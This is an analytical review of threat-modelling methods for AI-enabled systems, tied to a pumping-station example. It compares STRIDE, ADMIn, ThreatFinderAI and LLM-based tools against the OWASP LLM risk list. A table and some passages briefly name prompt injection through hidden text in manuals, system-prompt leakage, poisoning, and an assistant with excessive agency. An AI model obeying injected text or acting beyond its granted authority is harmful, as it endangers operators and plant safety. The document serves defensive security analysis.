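The two analysts have found 26 threats, so about 10 remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the analysts work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Two people trained in STRIDE will probably both miss the threat of the operator slowing the pump during the hourly reading. Shared blind spots like this make the estimate too low.

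Researchers usually compare results with a substitute for a full list of threats, such as an expert team's threat model or a public top-ten list. A real threat that is missing from the substitute is not credited, or even counts as an error. The level of detail also affects the comparison, because one analyst may write "someone tampers with the repair records" where another lists deletions, alterations and false additions as three threats.

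### The baseline from ordinary software

The standard reference point for ordinary software is a 2015 study of STRIDE by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's conclusion that STRIDE is lightweight but takes a relatively long time, and that analysts tend to miss threats when they use it. A fair test of a new method for AI should therefore compare it with the results people get with STRIDE, which fall well short of a perfect analysis.

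Mbaka and colleagues (2025) studied the later step of checking whether a finished STRIDE analysis is complete. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report that, in this study, descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams. This is compatible with Liebl and colleagues' experiment, in which better diagrams seemed to help students find attacks, because finding threats and checking a list are different tasks. At the pumping station, a reviewer should get a page of text along with the diagram, because the arrow for repair records does not show that those records supply the labels for the next model.

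### Three methods made for AI

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also tested methods designed for systems that use AI. They searched a database of research papers in June 2025, found 337 candidates and kept 8, two of which describe STRIDE-AI (2021). From these 8 papers, they chose three methods they considered suitable for generative AI.

The 2024 AI-as-a-service framework by Gülen and colleagues is the closest to ordinary STRIDE. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and sorts the assets into data, models, environment and processes. Each group has a list of STRIDE threats and possible defences. The lists include evasion, model extraction and membership inference, but not prompt injection.

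ADMIn stands for "attacks on dataset, model and input". Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, in *ADMIn*, start from a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, from setting requirements and preparing data to training and deployment. The analyst deletes the steps that a project does not use, adds any that are missing, and works through the rest in order. For each step, the analyst picks the relevant attacks from three groups:

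- Dataset: stealing or poisoning the data.
- Model: corrupting the model, copying it, or working out the rules it enforces.
- Input: prompt injection, evasion, denial of service, or interception of data on its way in or out.

An optional last step translates the attacks into STRIDE categories. ADMIn puts evasion under spoofing, whereas other classifications put it in different categories.

Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn with the developers of two image-recognition products, one that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs and one that finds potholes. They concluded that an attacker could poison the species classifier by compromising the public collection that supplies its photographs. For the pothole detector, they set aside data interception because the developers trusted their cloud provider. The developers were able to follow the procedure in both cases, but how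 many threats they missed is unknown because there was no reference list to compare against.

ADMIn tells analysts to delete steps from the diagram that the product doesn't have. Neither product had a step for evaluating the model after deployment, so the analysts deleted it. At the pumping station, this would remove the point in the diagram where somebody might notice a poisoned model. The analyst should record the lack of monitoring as a finding before deleting the step.

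*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes ThreatFinderAI, a software tool for threat modelling in seven steps. The user names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data, and then draws the system using 72 symbols for AI assets. The software extracts the assets from the drawing and looks up matching threats in catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS. The user then decides which threats are relevant, chooses defences and can estimate the financial risk.

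### The comparison on one company's system

The test system belonged to a small or medium-sized company. It uses a commercial language model to help read customers' emails and PDF attachments and produce market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied each method to the four processes that use AI and to the data flows into and out of them.

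They measured the results against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common risks in software that uses language models. The table follows the 2025 edition. The examples for the station's assistant are illustrative and do not come from OWASP.

| OWASP risk | Example at the pumping station | AI-as-a-service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in a manual changes a work order | No | Yes | Yes |
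| Sensitive information disclosure | A draft for a contractor includes confidential failure data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | Someone has altered the language model before the vendor installs it | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | False documents corrupt the material that shapes the assistant's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | Maintenance software runs the assistant's text as a command | No | No | No |
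| Excessive agency | The assistant can issue orders when it only needs to draft them | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | The assistant reveals standing instructions that contain a password | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Someone manipulates the index that finds passages in manuals | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | The assistant invents a bolt torque | No | No | No |
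| Unbounded consumption | Very long documents delay urgent work orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI-as-a-service framework covered 3 of the 9 applicable risks, and the other two methods covered 4 each. All three missed the same five risks. These included supply chain risks, even though the company buys its language model from outside, and excessive agency, even though the software writes reports for customers.

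The methods do best on attacks against data, models and inputs, which researchers have studied for years, and worst on harm that comes from what the company allows the software to do or from people who believe its output. The earlier comparison with OWASP's agent list showed that STRIDE has a similar gap for agents. A station that switched from STRIDE to one of these methods would still need to ask separately what the assistant may do and who checks its work.

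Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues conclude that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support, although it covered the same four risks as ADMIn. It leads only when each affected part of the diagram counts separately, which gives 21 entries for ThreatFinderAI, 18 for ADMIn and 15 for the AI-as-a-service framework. More entries are better only if they are correct, and the comparison does not measure false threats or compare the hours each method took. The researchers also had to judge which threats matched which OWASP risks, and they left out doubtful matches, so another team might have given the methods slightly more credit.

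In a later survey, seven members of the company's development team rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven questions, including those about finding AI threats and the effort of regular use. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats that involve human behaviour. One developer wrote of data leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". Others wanted templates, short training sessions and a link to the team's ticketing system.

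The developers based these ratings on a report of the results and did not use any of the methods, so they could only guess how much effort each would take. The report also included the number of OWASP risks each method had covered, so their preference for ThreatFinderAI is not independent confirmation that it works better.

### Can people without security training use ThreatFinderAI?

Von der Assen and colleagues asked people to use their tool, ThreatFinderAI. Four experts first wrote a threat model by hand for a platform that shares clinical data and trains models on it, and found 44 threats. Seven participants without cybersecurity knowledge, including two data scientists, a pharmacist and a lawyer, then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool.

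The experts judged that four of the seven participants had found every relevant threat. These four were the two data scientists, a software graduate and, more surprisingly, the pharmacist, who had little or no understanding of AI. The paper's conclusion that "participants effectively identified all potential threats" overstates this result, since the other three did not.

The result also depends on how the tool works. Its catalogue holds 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list. A user who accepted the whole catalogue would find every threat on the list, but 52 of the 96 (54%) would not be on it. Discarding threats that do not apply is harder, and the paper does not count false threats, though it acknowledges that users need better filters.

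Participants' usability scores ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged 62, a little below the 68 that usability researchers often treat as typical. A plant engineer could probably use the tool to start a discussion, with a security specialist cutting the list down afterwards.

ThreatFinderAI's financial estimates also need checking. In a second trial, a law firm considering a language model for drafting letters estimated that a data leak could drive customers away between zero and five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. A rough calculation gives 2.5 events at about 250,000 francs each, or about 630,000 francs over the decade. The tool's middle estimate was 1.8 million. Some of the difference may come from how the software turns ranges into probability distributions, but a gap this large is a good reason to do the sum by hand before using the figure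 to justify a budget.

### Threat models written by language models

ThreatFinderAI looks up threats in catalogues, but a language model can generate them from a description of the system. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe possible threats for organisations with few security staff. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) presents ASTRAL, which tries to reconstruct the design of an industrial or medical system from incomplete diagrams. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) compares eight models that other groups built.

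| Study | Task | Reference answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grofsky | Write 18 threats for each of 15 systems, 30 times | 243 threats from published expert case studies | In 14 cases, reliably more than half of the runs had at least one close match |
| Huang and colleagues | Reconstruct three systems and analyse their risks | None | 14 practitioners rated usefulness 4.64 out of 5 and reliability 4.00 |
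| Pourhanifeh and colleagues | Sort six known 5G threats into STRIDE categories | A published expert classification | No model was reliable enough for threat modelling |

### AegisShield and the easy pass mark

AegisShield always generates three threats for each STRIDE category. Grofsky ran it 30 times on each case, which produced 8,100 threats, and scored how similar in meaning they were to the experts' threats. Of the 21,870 comparisons, 1,594 (7.3%) scored 0.7 or more, which counted as a close match. Most pairs should not match, because two threats in the same category can be quite different, so this low share does not show that the tool failed.

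The pass mark is a bigger problem, because a run succeeded if it contained one close match. The average case had about 16 expert threats, so a run could miss 15 of them and still count as a success. The test shows that GPT-4o can often write a threat that an expert would recognise, but it is weak evidence about recall. The fixed number of threats also limits what one run can find. If the station had 40 distinct threats, a run with 18 entries could cover at most 45% of them, unless an entry combined several.

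Threats described in similar words can need different defences. "An intruder alters the pressure readings" calls for a check on the sensors, while "an intruder alters the repair records" calls for a protected copy of the failure history. GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the published case studies, which would make the matches less impressive.

Grofsky then had AegisShield link each threat to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK. It found a link for 6,921 of the 8,100 threats (85.4%), with the highest rate for spoofing (94.0%) and the lowest for repudiation (73.5%). These rates include every link, whether or not it was correct. When AegisShield found no link, the search term was typically too vague, such as "message tampering". In 93 cases the model invented an ATT&CK identifier, an error that software can catch automatically.

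AegisShield takes less than ten minutes to produce a threat model, including suggested defences and a report. Grofsky compares this with the hours or days reported for manual STRIDE in earlier publications. The comparison leaves out the time needed to check the output, which may be the longest part of the job. If an engineer spent five minutes on each of 18 threats, the review would take an hour and a half.

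### ASTRAL and missing documents

ASTRAL uses a language model, Mistral Medium 3.1, to read whatever diagram is available and describe the system's components, data flows and trust boundaries. It then lists threats, draws an attack tree and builds a Bayesian network that estimates the risk. Huang and colleagues tried it on a medical system, solar inverters and a heating system like the one in Ukraine that attackers disrupted with the FrostyGoop malware.

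The researchers changed one feature of the design at a time and ran each version ten times to see which features mattered. Replacing the diagrams with text reduced the average number of trust boundaries from 6.5 to 3.7 for the solar inverters and from 5.1 to 3.9 for the heating system, which suggests that diagrams help.

Other results are harder to interpret because there is no correct diagram to compare them with. When the researchers made the model's output more random, the average number of boundaries rose from 5.1 to 7.5 for the heating system and from 4.8 to 7.9 for the medical one. They suggest that randomness helps the model find hidden boundaries, but a setting that makes the output less random also raised both averages, to 6.7 and 8.6. The extra boundaries may be real, or the model may have invented them.

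A second language model scored each description for coherence. In all three cases, the version without ASTRAL's written rules got the highest or near-highest scores, even though it failed to produce a usable attack model. A coherent threat model can still be useless, so a plant should not rely on one language model's scores to judge another's output.

ASTRAL prompts its model not to infer anything beyond what is visible in the diagram, but Huang and colleagues credit the tool with filling in missing details, such as how operators log in to controllers. An engineer should check each of these details on site. ASTRAL can help by listing the information it lacks, such as network segmentation or links to safety systems, and at an old plant this list may be more useful than the risk score.

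The scores look more precise than they are. For the heating system, ASTRAL multiplied a 0.3404 chance of a successful attack by a 0.6204 chance of severe impact and reported a risk of 21.12%. Some of the inputs are doubtful. The tool's calibration raised the exposure probability from 0.47 to 0.50 for weak login protection on an operator screen, and from 0.11 to 0.48 for physical access to an inverter's ports. This adjustment needs an explanation, because it gives a weakness that requires a site visit almost the same probability as a remote one.

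The 14 practitioners came from the lead researcher's professional network. They saw a demonstration and could then try the tool. One called it a strong "first-cut" tool, and others reported inconsistent results and slow generation of attack paths. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured trust and usefulness, not accuracy.

### Sorting threats that somebody has already found

Pourhanifeh and colleagues set an easier task and still found unreliable results. They gave each model a description of a known threat to a 5G mobile network and asked which STRIDE categories applied. They tested 52 combinations of model, prompt and settings, using relatively small models that anyone can download, some with extra training on telecommunications or security documents.

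The extra training did not help consistently. Larger models generally did better. Some answers contained categories that do not exist in STRIDE or labels that contradicted the model's explanation, and some were empty or looked like computer code. The models also tended to give an answer when they should have indicated uncertainty. In earlier work on commercial models, AbdulGhaffar and colleagues found a subtler error, in which the model misread whose point of view the threat described.

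Six threats are too few to measure small differences between models. The prompt with worked examples also had no example of repudiation, because the only one available was in the test. The failures still matter to a utility that wants to keep its diagrams on site, since small downloadable models are the easiest to run there. Sending the diagrams to an outside service avoids relying on small models but reveals the plant's weaknesses to another company.

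None of these studies shows what the best current models can do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably write better threat descriptions. Checking for missed threats remains difficult, however good the model is.

### What carries over to a plant

The company's business reporting system in the 2026 comparison resembles the station's assistant, because both read documents from outsiders and write text that people rely on. The finding that all three methods overlooked excessive agency and misinformation is therefore directly useful for the assistant. It is much less useful for the failure-prediction model, because the reporting system has no sensors, machinery or retraining loop, and OWASP's list covers only language models.

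The ranking could easily change on another system. The difference between 3 and 4 out of 9 is one risk, prompt injection, and it would disappear on a system that accepts only sensor readings. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also think ADMIn's ratings may be lower because the company trains no models of its own. The station's vendor does train models, so ADMIn's questions about datasets and training would be more useful there.

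Two of AegisShield's 15 cases are closer to an industrial plant than the rest. In the case about TOREADOR, the platform from the solar power study, all 30 runs produced at least one close match. In the case about connected devices in the energy sector, only 19 of 30 runs did, the lowest rate of any case. Grofsky suggests that the experts in that case used different threat lists from AegisShield's, so the low score may reflect differences in vocabulary as much as missed threats. The two results differ too much to provide a dependable success rate for plants.

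The station's engineers could get better evidence by testing an AI tool on their own diagram. They already know several threats that a good analysis should find: deleted failure records, a moved vibration sensor, a pump slowed during the hourly reading, hidden text in a manual, and a healthy pump taken out of service at peak demand. They could run the tool ten times and count how often it finds each one, and how often it lists threats to equipment the station does not have. If a threat appears in 3 of the 10 runs, a single run would miss it about 70% of the time. Combining five runs would reduce the chance of missing it to about 17% (0.7⁵) if the runs were independent, but someone would have to read five times as many threats.
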